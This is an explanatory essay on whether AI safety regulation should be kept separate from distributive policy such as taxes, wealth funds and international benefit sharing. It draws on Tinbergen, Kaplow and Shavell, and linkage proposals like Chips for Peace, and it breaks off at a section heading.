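# Whether distributive aims should be kept separate from AI safety regulation

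## Two aims and the ways they can be joined

Governments that make policy for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually have two aims. They want to prevent severe harm, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer networks or escaping its operators' control. They also care about how the gains and losses from AI are distributed, including who earns the profits, whose jobs disappear and which countries can use the best systems. Lawmakers, economists and diplomats disagree about whether the same laws and institutions should handle both.

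A *safety regime* is the body of laws, standards, treaties and agencies meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is an example. From 1 January 2027, it requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A *distributive aim* is a goal about who gets the income, access, power or protection that AI produces or takes away. The National Workforce Transition Fund, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026, has a distributive aim rather than a safety aim. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff.

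Within a country, distributive policy comes in two kinds. *Redistribution* moves income or wealth from some people to others after they have earned it, mainly through taxes and transfers. *Predistribution* shapes ownership, access and bargaining power so that incomes are more even before any tax. A yearly payment to every resident out of tax revenue is redistribution. Giving the public shares in AI companies, or giving small firms cheap computing power, is predistribution. In both cases, a legislature and a tax authority back the policy and can collect from an unwilling company.

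### Sharing benefits between countries

No tax authority has that power over states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses the term *benefit sharing* for deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's gains. A country that hosts leading AI companies shares only what it agrees to share, and it can stop. If it does, a recipient that had planned around the promised benefits could be more dependent and more exposed than if it had been promised nothing. The domestic argument is therefore largely about how a state should use its existing powers, while the international one is about what would get a state to share.

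Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a country or company could share, which correspond roughly to three stages in making and selling AI.

- *Development resources* are the inputs: computing power, data, skilled people, and information about how to train models. States could pool computing power much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or pay for cloud computing on behalf of developers in poorer countries.
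- *Access to systems* means use of the finished product, through consumer applications, through programming interfaces on which other firms can build, or through open-source models that anyone may download.
- *Financial proceeds* are money or claims on money, such as cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global AI development fund.

Money, computing power and AI models differ in who gains first and in how easily the giver can take them back. Money can go straight to people in need, whereas computing power helps local developers first and other citizens only if the developers build something useful. A provider can adjust or withdraw cloud computing at any time, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A scheme that makes benefits depend on good conduct therefore cannot rely on threatening to withdraw such a model. All three forms also have a more basic limit,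 because about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection.

Benefit sharing has several motives. One is growth and development in low- and middle-income countries, where AI could raise productivity and improve health care or schooling. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, nearly 700 million people were living in extreme poverty, and only 17% of the targets under the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals were on track for 2030. Another motive is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. A third is the giver's geopolitical interest. The United States or China may share AI to win partners, open markets for its companies, secure help in enforcing export controls, or bring other countries into safety agreements.

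These motives can conflict. Suppose a recipient gets computing power on condition that it builds no competing models and buys cloud services only from the provider. This might serve the provider's strategy and even speed up growth, while defeating the recipient's wish for independence. One party may also see the other's incentive as coercion, which Dennis and colleagues list among the main hazards of benefit sharing.

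Safety differs economically from most of these benefits. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) starts from the textbook definition of a public good as something everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. If a Californian developer averts a global catastrophe, people in Kenya are safer whether or not Kenya contributed anything. States and companies therefore have a reason to rely on others to provide safety. Chips, paid access and cash are different because whoever holds them can refuse to hand them over. A trade of benefits for safety commitments is conceivable only because a state can withhold the benefits.

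Blomquist and colleagues describe two ways the aims affect each other even when they are handled in separate laws. Safety requirements could hinder poorer countries' use of AI to reduce poverty. Some safety research makes AI systems more capable, so a state that shares its safety knowledge may also be sharing dangerous capabilities.

### Five degrees of joining

The loosest arrangement is *separate laws and separate bodies*. New York assigns the RAISE Act to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. Warner's workforce fund would need its own federal statute and administrators. Either could change or end without affecting the other.

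The next way to join the two aims is *one law with separate parts*. California's SB 53 combines safety duties for AI developers with a plan for a public computing cluster. The legislature passes or rejects the parts together, but each has its own rules once enacted. *Global Governance of AI*, by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation concerned with extreme risks, describes an international version. It lists benefit sharing as one of seven building blocks of a global regime; the others include red lines, safety standards and compliance mechanisms.

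In a *linkage*, a party receives benefits only if it accepts and keeps safety commitments. The usual precedent is Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology while seeking to limit the spread of weapons. Dennis and colleagues sketch an AI equivalent, a "Grand Bargain" in which member countries commit to safe development and keep high-risk models away from non-members. Domestic law uses the same device for other purposes, and a second Warner bill would make data centres' tax benefits conditional on efficiency and sustainability standards. Conditions can also work against regulation. An executive order of December 2025 cut off part of a federal broadband programme's money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

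The two aims are joined more tightly still when *one instrument serves both*. An instrument is a single policy tool, such as a testing duty, a licence, a tax or a fund. A corrective tax, which makes a firm pay for the harm or risk it imposes on others, could serve both aims if the state paid the revenue out to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund bill is another example. The commission running the fund would pay dividends, and *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the commission would also have power to block company decisions that hurt the public.

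The last way to join the two aims is *one body with both mandates*. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps its member states develop nuclear energy through technical cooperation, and its inspectors check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

These five ways of joining the aims do not follow a strict order from loose to tight. An agency with two mandates may keep its instruments entirely separate, with one department for grants and another for inspections. The aims are then tightly joined in the institution but loosely joined in every other respect.

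| Arrangement | Instruments | Law or agreement | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate laws and bodies | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| One law with separate parts | Separate | Shared | Either |
| Linkage | Separate, but one depends on the other | Usually shared | Either |
| One instrument for both aims | Shared | Shared | Usually shared |
| One body with both mandates | Either | Either | Shared |

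The word "separate" can thus refer to the aim, the instrument, the law or the institution, and much of the dispute arises because people mean different ones. An economist who wants one tool for safety and another for income may not mind if parliament enacts both in a single act. A legislator who wants two bills may only think they are more likely to pass that way, and have no view about which agency should run each policy. Someone who thinks workers deserve a voice in a safety agency is making a claim about institutions, and may or may not think that safety rules are a sensible way to raise pay.

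Sanders's bills show that the two aims can be joined in a politician's goals but separated in the laws he proposes. He wants to restrain AI and to spread its proceeds, and he has put forward separate bills, one for a wealth fund in June 2026 and one to ban superintelligence in September. But the wealth fund bill itself combines the two aims, since it provides for both dividends and a power to block decisions.

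### Rules and proposals in December 2026

AI safety law is furthest along in the European Union, though parts of it have been delayed. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and it requires the makers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). An amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. One of the law's new prohibitions, which covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who have not consented, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European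 Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually identify it by computing power or revenue. New York uses both tests. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer, and one with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, is a "large" frontier developer with heavier duties, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies of that size. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect with the New York act on 1 January 2027 and also requires independent audits, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. California's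 law has been in force since January 2026.

Congress has not passed a comparable statute. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Much of the argument over the bill is about *preemption*, which is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The July text would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep any more protective state law in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to press reports summarised in *November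 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of that month, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The Sanders bill goes much further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause some advanced development and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with power to approve models before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that it was still in committee in November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, it will lapse. Sanders says he will reintroduce it.

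The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and senior executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Each company made four commitments, all about safety: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee these measures. The accord has no legal force, although its text allows for governments to write the measures into law later (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

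The main American distributive measures are still proposals. The Sanders fund would take half the stock of the largest AI companies into public ownership. Warner's workforce fund would draw on revenue connected with the depreciation of data centre equipment. A third bill, from Warner and the Republican Senator Mike Rounds, would set up an Economy of the Future Commission to advise Congress on helping workers as AI changes the labour market. Benefit sharing between countries has so far relied on pledges. In 2024, for example, an American-led partnership promised $100 million for training and wider AI access in developing countries.

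The safety rules that bind companies mostly contain no distributive measures, and plans to spread AI's gains mostly have not been enacted. There are three competing positions on what legislatures should do. Defenders of *separation* would pursue safety and distribution through different instruments, each designed for its own aim. Supporters of *linkage* would use AI's benefits as an inducement, available only to parties that accept safety commitments and keep them. Advocates of *joint treatment* want one law or body to decide both sets of questions, arguing that any decision about which risks to allow also determines who will bear them.

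## The case for separate instruments

Defenders of separation think safety licences, tests and liability rules should reduce harm up to the point where further reductions cost more than they are worth, while taxes and transfers should determine how money is distributed. They can therefore support both strict safety rules and heavy redistribution. Most of their case comes from general economics, much of it written decades before governments regulated AI. The rest concerns regulators, who may be easier to hold to account when they have only one job.

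### Counting targets and instruments

The oldest part of the argument comes from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. Economists were using systems of equations to predict employment or prices from tax rates and other policies. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) started instead from the outcomes a government had chosen as targets and solved for the policies, or instruments, that would produce them. Such a system generally has a single solution only if it has as many unknowns as equations, so a government with two independent targets needs at least two independent instruments. With one instrument it can usually hit only one target, and with three it can choose among several ways of hitting both.

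In an invented example, a government wants to cut an index of AI risk by 10 points and raise $25 billion a year for public payments. Each time it tightens its safety standard by one step, the index falls by 2 points and the treasury loses $1 billion, because companies earn less and pay less tax. Each percentage point added to a tax raises $3 billion and leaves risk unchanged. The government can meet both aims by tightening the standard by five steps, which loses $5 billion, and raising the tax rate by 10 percentage points, which brings in $30 billion. If it had only the safety standard, it could raise the $25 billion only by loosening the standard by 25 steps, which would increase the risk index by 50 points.

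Tinbergen's rule alone does not justify separation. It requires at least as many instruments as targets, but each instrument need not serve only one target, and in most economic models each affects several. The safety standard in the example affects both targets. Separate bodies can still work there because the tax does not affect the risk. Safety officials can set the standard without knowing the tax rate, and tax officials can set the rate once they know the standard. If the tax also changed the risk, for instance by driving developers to countries with laxer rules, the two groups would have to decide together.

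A policymaker who gives one instrument two targets may miss both. *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* models a central bank that sets monetary policy by a rule with targets for inflation and employment. In the model, the economy generally settles at a point that meets neither target. This compromise might still be better than ignoring employment, so the result is mainly a reason to look for a second instrument.

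The same arithmetic applies to accident law. *Optimal Techniques of Redistribution* (Curran 1997), a survey of the economic literature, describes a model by Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson in which a policymaker has three goals: to keep the total cost of accidents down, to give people who might injure others the right incentives, and to reach a chosen distribution of income. The policymaker can achieve all three by setting the standard of care, the damages and a separate transfer of money. If one or two of those tools are missing, the policymaker can achieve all three goals only by coincidence.

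### Choosing programmes by their total benefit

Counting instruments does not show which of them should be used to redistribute. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) addressed this question in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*. In their model, combining taxes with programmes chosen to favour the poor was never better than redistributing through taxes alone.

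In the model, people differ in their ability to earn. The government can observe their incomes but cannot observe their ability or how much leisure they take. It runs a programme whose benefits depend on income. Write T(z) for the tax that someone with income z would pay if the programme did not exist, and b(z) for the programme's money value to that person. When the government introduces the programme, it can change the tax to

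T′(z) = T(z) + b(z).

If each person pays extra tax equal to the benefit they receive from a programme, nobody is better or worse off than before, and nobody has a new reason to work more or less. The government then holds the programme's benefit minus its cost, and can share this out however it likes. A larger net benefit leaves more to share, whoever received the benefit at first. The government should therefore choose the programme with the largest net benefit and use the tax system to decide who gains.

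Suppose a government is choosing between two defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The first has a net benefit of $100 million, of which the richer half of the population receives $80 million. The second has a net benefit of $80 million, of which the poorer half receives $60 million. The second gives the poorer half more, but the government can help both halves more by choosing the first and transferring $45 million from the richer half to the poorer half. The poorer half then ends up with $65 million instead of $60 million, and the richer half with $35 million instead of $20 million. The poorer half's benefit also exceeds the richer half's by less ($30 million instead of $40 million), so people lose less by earning more.

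Hylland and Zeckhauser identified several cases where the proof fails or only partly applies. It does not cover programmes whose benefits depend on ability itself, or programmes that people enjoy more when they have more leisure. The exception closest to AI safety concerns people who have the same income but fare differently. If a failing AI system shuts down the hospital in one town, an income tax cannot compensate the residents, because it treats them the same as people elsewhere with the same income. In such cases Hylland and Zeckhauser would accept a smaller total benefit for a more even spread within each income group. A safety regulator can therefore have good reason to consider who bears a risk, even if it leaves the overall distribution of income to the tax authority.

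### The double distortion

Fifteen years later, in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, Harvard law professors Kaplow and Shavell (1994) extended the argument from public programmes to legal rules, by which they meant all rules outside the tax and welfare systems. Many legal scholars had concluded that legal rules should do some of the redistributing because income taxes discourage work. Kaplow and Shavell agreed that income taxes discourage work, but replied that a legal rule that takes money from people as they earn more discourages it just as much.

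In a simple example, high earners pay 30% income tax, and an inefficient legal rule transfers another 1% of their income to the poor, so they lose 31 cents of each extra dollar. If the government replaces the rule with an efficient one and raises the tax to 31%, they still lose 31 cents and have the same reason to work. The poor can receive the same money without the waste the old rule caused.

The fuller example concerns accidents that people can make less likely by taking care. Under strict liability, anyone who causes harm pays for all of it, so people take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Each person's expected accident costs under this efficient rule are $1,000, which includes precautions, harm suffered and damages paid, minus damages received.

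Suppose courts instead award higher damages against rich injurers and lower damages against poor ones. Expected costs fall by $500 for people with no income and rise by $1,000 for people with incomes of $100,000. The change rises linearly with income, so people with incomes below $33,333 gain and those with higher incomes lose. The rule also leads rich people to spend too much on precautions and poor people to spend too little.

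An existing income tax takes 20% of income above $10,000. Anyone below that level receives 20% of the shortfall, so a person with no income gets $2,000. Someone who earns an extra $1,000 pays $200 more in tax and expects to bear $15 more in accident costs, so the redistributive rule is in effect an additional income tax of 1.5%.

Kaplow and Shavell then restore the efficient rule and redistribute through the tax system instead. The tax rate becomes 21.5%, and a person with no income now receives $2,500. The table is derived from their figures.

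| Income | Accident costs, redistributive rule | Original tax | Total | Accident costs, efficient rule | New tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | −$2,000 | −$1,500 | $1,000 | −$2,500 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $1,250 | $8,000 | $9,250 | $1,000 | $8,250 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |

At every income the two totals are the same, so people are as well off as before and have the same incentive to work. If incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the middle row also gives the averages for the whole population. Accident costs average $1,250 per person under the redistributive rule and $1,000 under the efficient one. Damages don't contribute to this difference, because what one person pays another receives. The extra $250 is wasted because some people take too much care and others too little. After the change, the government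 collects that $250 instead, raising tax revenue from $8,000 to $8,250 per person, and can use it to make everyone better off.

Redistribution discourages work however a government does it, and redistribution through a legal rule also distorts the conduct that the rule governs. This combination is the *double distortion*. For AI, too little care is a greater worry than too much. A safety law designed to redistribute would demand more of Google than of a struggling start-up whose model was just as dangerous, so the start-up would test less than it should.

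Under separation, a law can still treat rich and poor parties differently for reasons of efficiency. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a precaution that takes an hour and prevents $15 of expected harm. It is worthwhile for someone who could otherwise earn $10 in that hour, but not for someone who could earn $20. By similar reasoning, New York could justify its heavier duties for high-revenue developers if their models reach more people, or if the fixed costs of compliance would ruin smaller firms. A wish to take money from rich companies would not justify those duties.

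Kaplow and Shavell also compare legal rules with taxes on particular goods, using yachts as their example. A rule that requires excessive care from yacht owners wastes money on precautions and discourages both yachting and work. A special tax on yachts avoids the excessive precautions but still has the other two effects. An income tax discourages work but doesn't make yachting less attractive relative to golf. They therefore rank the income tax first, the special tax second and the redistributive legal rule last. On that ranking, a special tax on AI services would be better than a redistributive safety rule, but a general tax would usually be better still.

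Another reason to keep a distributive charge off a safety licence is that the licence may cover the wrong thing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies in a theoretical economy transformed by advanced AI. A tax on AI software, such as a charge on each unit of text a model processes, does the least to reduce inequality. Software in that economy is comparatively abundant, while computing hardware and robots are scarce, so the owners of hardware and robots gradually collect almost all the income. Safety officials would license models because of what the models can do, but tax officials would need to tax the hardware. This finding depends on the paper's assumptions about which inputs stay scarce. If it is wrong, keeping the charge separate lets tax officials change what they tax without rewriting the safety law.

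### Assumptions and a concession

The argument depends on the government making the matching change in taxes. If a legislature restores the efficient rule in Kaplow and Shavell's example but leaves the tax unchanged, the person with no income loses $500 and the person with $100,000 gains $1,000. Critics focus on this difference between what a government could do with taxes and what it does. Kaplow and Shavell answer that courts could hardly redistribute much without legislators noticing, and that legislatures control many of the rules anyway. This answer has some force for AI, since a Congress that refused to tax AI wealth would also have to vote for any safety law with distributive terms. It has less force where an agency's existing powers are broad enough for it to act without a new vote.

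Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof assumes that a government decides on taxes and programmes together, but real governments decide most things one at a time. They wrote that if the two sets of decisions were completely unconnected, a group with distributive goals should pursue them in both. If there were some connection, it should put more effort into taxes without necessarily neglecting other programmes. They also thought that well-off voters might be more willing to pay for poor people's housing than to give them the same amount in cash. Their strongest conclusion therefore applies to a well-coordinated government, and they declined to make firm policy recommendations.

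Several other assumptions matter for AI:

- People have to notice what a legal rule costs them as they earn more. If they did not, the rule might discourage work less than a tax. Kaplow and Shavell think people would notice a large effect, and they see no reason to expect underestimates rather than overestimates.
- The theory is about the overall distribution of income and leaves aside what people deserve. An illustrator who says that a developer owes her money for training a model on her drawings is making a claim of entitlement, which a change in income tax does not answer.
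- The promise that everyone gains is exact only in the model. In practice some people would gain more than others at the same income, and a few might lose.
- The government may sometimes want to favour or penalise an activity because of how it affects people's willingness to work. Kaplow and Shavell accept this exception but point out that it gives no general reason to favour whatever the poor do.

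Economists are still working out how far the theory extends. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that an income tax is enough for redistribution when people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences meet a technical condition. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) also allows for different tastes, and identifies conditions under which governments should still leave the markets for goods undistorted. Those conditions will not always hold, so the theory supports a presumption in favour of redistributing through taxes but does not rule out other methods.

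The argument's main premise, that a better way to redistribute is already available, applies only to domestic policy, because there is no international income tax. Someone who wants AI safety treaties to leave out benefit sharing can still appeal to Tinbergen's rule or to the value of clear mandates.

Even within a country, Kaplow and Shavell recommend that analysts study the distributive effects of legal rules, because tax designers need to know about effects that ordinary income statistics would miss. A safety agency that followed this advice might publish an estimate of how its testing rules changed the price of AI services for small firms. It would not loosen the tests in response. The tax authority or the legislature would decide whether the firms needed help.

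### A safety licence with a charge attached

The accident example is about how much people work and how much care they take. AI regulation also depends on whether developers submit to it at all, and a distributive charge can make them less willing to do so. The figures in the following example are invented.

A developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and needs a licence to train its most advanced models. The licence requires tests, audits and safety staff, which together cost $50 million a year. The company could avoid the licence requirement, and save the $50 million, by keeping a training run just below the computing threshold, dividing a project among affiliates or describing a new model as an update to an old one.

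The legislature then decides that households should share in the gains from AI. It attaches a charge of 2% of revenue to the licence and pays them the proceeds. The charge comes to $200 million, so a developer that escapes the licence now saves $250 million, five times as much as before. This gives developers more reason to avoid supervision without making the tests stricter or the models safer.

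A company that cared only about money would compare this saving with the penalty for evasion multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the regulator catches half of all evaders, the penalty needed to deter evasion is more than $100 million without the charge and more than $500 million with it. If the law caps the penalty at $400 million, the regulator has to catch more than one evader in eight without the charge and more than five in eight with it. Companies also care about their reputations and staying out of court, which makes evasion less attractive than it is in this calculation. Still, the largest fine under New York's RAISE Act is $3 million, so a legislature that added a charge of this size to a comparable law would depend heavily on those other motives.

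The legislature could instead collect the $200 million through a general tax that the developer owes whether or not it holds a licence. Escaping the licence would again save only $50 million. The developer might still try to avoid the tax, for example by moving profits between subsidiaries, but its models would stay under safety supervision.

The comparison changes if the company can escape both the licence and the tax by moving abroad. It would save $250 million by moving, whichever way the legislature had collected the money. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar problem with taxes on data centres' electricity or water, which might lead companies to seek the lowest taxes or move their computing overseas. A tax on sales to domestic customers would be harder to escape, because the company would owe it wherever it had its headquarters.

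The example also assumes that the legislature chose the 2% rate to raise money. If the $200 million were an estimate of the expected harm from the developer's models, the charge would be a corrective tax, and moving it into general taxation would remove a reason to build safer models. Defenders of separation can accept a charge on a safety licence if it falls as the danger falls, but they object to one that depends on how much the government wants to redistribute.

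### Regulators with one goal

A distributive charge also affects the regulator. In the example, an agency that refused the licence would cost households $200 million a year. Its director would have to explain the missing payments to legislators, and though the refusal might have prevented an accident, nobody could prove it. Under a general tax, the refusal might still reduce government revenue if the company's business shrank, but the treasury would bear that loss and the safety agency would have no payments to protect.

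A regulator with two goals also has more to bargain over. A developer might offer free AI tutoring for poor schools and ask for a shorter testing period in return. If the agency's duties include widening access to AI, its officials can reasonably consider the offer, and some such deals may be good ones. Officials whose mandate covers only safety have no authority to make that trade. The developer can still take its offer to the education department, which has no power over the tests.

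An agency with one goal is also easier to judge. Officials with two goals can answer a complaint about missed inspections by citing the number of households that received payments, and few statutes specify how much progress on one goal makes up for a shortfall on the other. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that lawmakers without a clear goal risk being overwhelmed by the range of AI's effects. It sorts the harms into six categories, with inequality from automation in one and security threats in another, and its design questions include whether regulation is the right tool at all.

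Distributive and safety aims can still conflict when mandates are clear. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that a measure which spreads control of AI more widely may also make rules harder to enforce. If a government's competition and safety agencies disagree, somebody has to choose between them. Separation leaves that choice to elected politicians, who can make it openly but may also avoid making it.

Safety is also hard to measure. Ten years without a catastrophe might mean that an agency did excellent work or that the danger was small. Legislators can check whether it completed its inspections and investigated incidents, but these are only indirect evidence that it made a disaster less likely. So the argument from clear mandates is plausible but weaker than the argument from double distortion, and its strength depends on how agencies with two mandates behave in practice.

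### Separation in the AI debate

The case for separate instruments in AI policy is mostly an application of this general theory. Kaplow and Shavell wrote about accident law, and Hylland and Zeckhauser about government programmes. Writers on AI who come closest to this case tend to make a different point or accept only part of the theory.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, makes the closest political argument for separation. It compares safety advocates to an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid and spends her spare time campaigning for zoning reform. People who disagree with her about zoning will trust her less about the asteroid. The essay blames part of the polarisation over climate change on activists who took up many other causes and so confirmed their opponents' suspicion that climate policy was part of a left-wing package. It recommends that AI safety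 organisations take no institutional position on anything else.

This is advice to campaigners about credibility, and the essay does not discuss how to distribute AI's gains. Its examples of distractions include immigration, housing and the Middle East. A safety organisation could follow the advice and still support a law that combined testing with a public fund, if that were the only safety law on offer, while an economist could campaign for both aims and still want separate instruments for them. Other writers think advocates should broaden their concerns. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, call for comprehensive support for workers as AI changes their jobs. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, warns that a safety movement that stays out of labour politics may find no politician willing to accept the consequences of backing its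 proposals.

Faivre and Cen argue that governments should match each AI tax to a specific harm and policy objective, and use taxes alongside other regulation. In their data centre example, a tax on electricity gives the owner a reason to use less of it, whereas a tax on reserved capacity gives the owner a reason to make demand steadier and easier to predict. A legislature that wants both results may need both taxes. But Faivre and Cen also think taxes on AI can correct harmful conduct, redistribute gains and pay for oversight, and they do not insist on a separate instrument for each purpose.

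They also give American legislators a practical reason to keep some measures apart. Congress can pass major tax legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 could therefore pass a tax on AI companies with Democratic votes alone while a safety bill waited for Republican support, although President Trump could veto either one.

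## The case for offering benefits in return for safety commitments

No authority can tax one state to compensate another, so a country that would lose from a treaty limiting AI can refuse to sign it. Supporters of linkage conclude that a safety agreement must include compensation for such countries, and that access to AI is the obvious thing to offer.

A state without frontier developers can still affect AI safety. It could host a company that wanted to escape stricter rules elsewhere, or build up its own computing power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO, and says that some states outside it could have a smaller but "non-negligible" capability to develop frontier AI. Since the danger would extend to everyone, the signatories would probably press those states to join.

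Without some inducement, such a state has little reason to agree. It would have to pay for regulators, turn away some investment and perhaps give up a national AI programme, yet it would get most of the added safety whether it signed or not. Benefits reserved for members give it a reason to join, whereas a distributive charge on a safety licence gives developers a reason to escape supervision.

### When a state would accept

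Let B be the yearly value of the benefits on offer, and M the value of the AI that the state could obtain without joining. Let p be the chance that the providers keep their promise, s the extra safety that the state gains from its own participation, and C the cost of complying. If the providers break their promise, the state falls back on M. It gains by joining when

p(B − M) + s > C.

In a hypothetical example, an agreement offers AI services, chips and training worth $3 billion a year to a state that could get $2 billion worth without joining. Compliance costs the state $500 million, and the extra safety is worth $50 million to it. If the providers are certain to deliver, joining brings $1.05 billion in added benefits, which exceeds the cost of compliance, so the state should join. If it sees only a 40% chance of delivery, the expected benefit falls to $450 million and it should refuse.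 The benefit is also $450 million if delivery is certain but a rival supplier will provide $2.6 billion worth of AI without conditions, so the state should refuse then too.

A member state may still cheat. By secretly dropping its safety rules, it would save $500 million and lose $50 million worth of safety, for a net gain of $450 million. If expulsion would cost it the full $1 billion advantage of membership, inspectors would need a better than 45% chance of catching it to deter cheating. But if half of that advantage came from models the state had already downloaded, expulsion would cost it only $500 million, and inspectors would need a better than 90% chance.

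Providers can make membership more attractive by offering more, which raises B, or by cutting off what the state used to buy, which lowers M. Most proposals combine the two.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a bargain led by the United States and its democratic allies, which most other states could join if they accepted the terms. The leading countries' bargaining power would come from chips. O'Keefe says they contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips.

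Members that gain most from AI would have to fund programmes for other members, especially those in the Global South. Recipients could choose subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local institutions, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipient states to help design the package from the start. He thinks the offer must be ambitious, partly because some people in the Global South feel that similar programmes in the past, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, delivered less than was promised.

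In return, each member would regulate its own frontier developers under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. It would monitor large computing providers to find out who was training frontier models. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. Members would also coordinate to prevent non-members from obtaining high-risk models, using cybersecurity rules and export controls on chips and perhaps cloud computing.

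A central organisation would publish the standards and send experts to check that governments were applying them. Members would also assess one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would supplement these checks with their own intelligence. O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows whether this can work at an acceptable cost. Engineers have proposed chips that could prove how their owners had used them, but a well-funded state might defeat such mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a method that suits a domestic regulator may not suit treaty inspectors.

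A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from new frontier hardware and software. But O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state defect with the computing power and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it already had. Expulsion would also end the organisation's inspections in a country that had just shown itself untrustworthy. Suspending some benefits first would keep the inspectors in place for longer.

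Providers can choose benefits that are easier to take back. They can offer monitored online access instead of model weights, computing power for running models but not for training them, or a narrow medical system instead of a general one. These restrictions make the bargain safer for the provider but less valuable to the recipient, who may ask for something else to make up the difference.

#### Offers that states do not need

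A state has no reason to accept safety commitments in return for a benefit it can already buy. Dennis and colleagues noted in 2025 that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1, and that market forces might spread AI's benefits without any special effort. O'Keefe expects competition from China, which may offer technological aid with fewer conditions. An agreement could instead offer things that companies do not supply at an affordable price, such as reserved computing capacity for public hospitals. It could also include the main rival suppliers. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies should be members, but without China the offer would be less attractive wherever Chinese systems were good enough.

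Other states may value the benefits too little to make safety commitments in return. China is trying to build its own semiconductor industry, and the more it succeeds, the less it would lose without foreign chips. A government that considers advanced AI essential to its defence may not give up its programme for any amount of cloud computing. To win over such a government, the United States might have to share power, for instance by giving it a vote on how to train or deploy the most capable models. A country without reliable electricity would also gain little from advanced chips, but might respond better to cash or investment in its grid.

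Linkage is therefore most likely to work with countries that want advanced AI, cannot build it and have no good alternative supplier. This group may include much of the world, but it excludes the states closest to the frontier, whose participation matters most.

### Certification and trade

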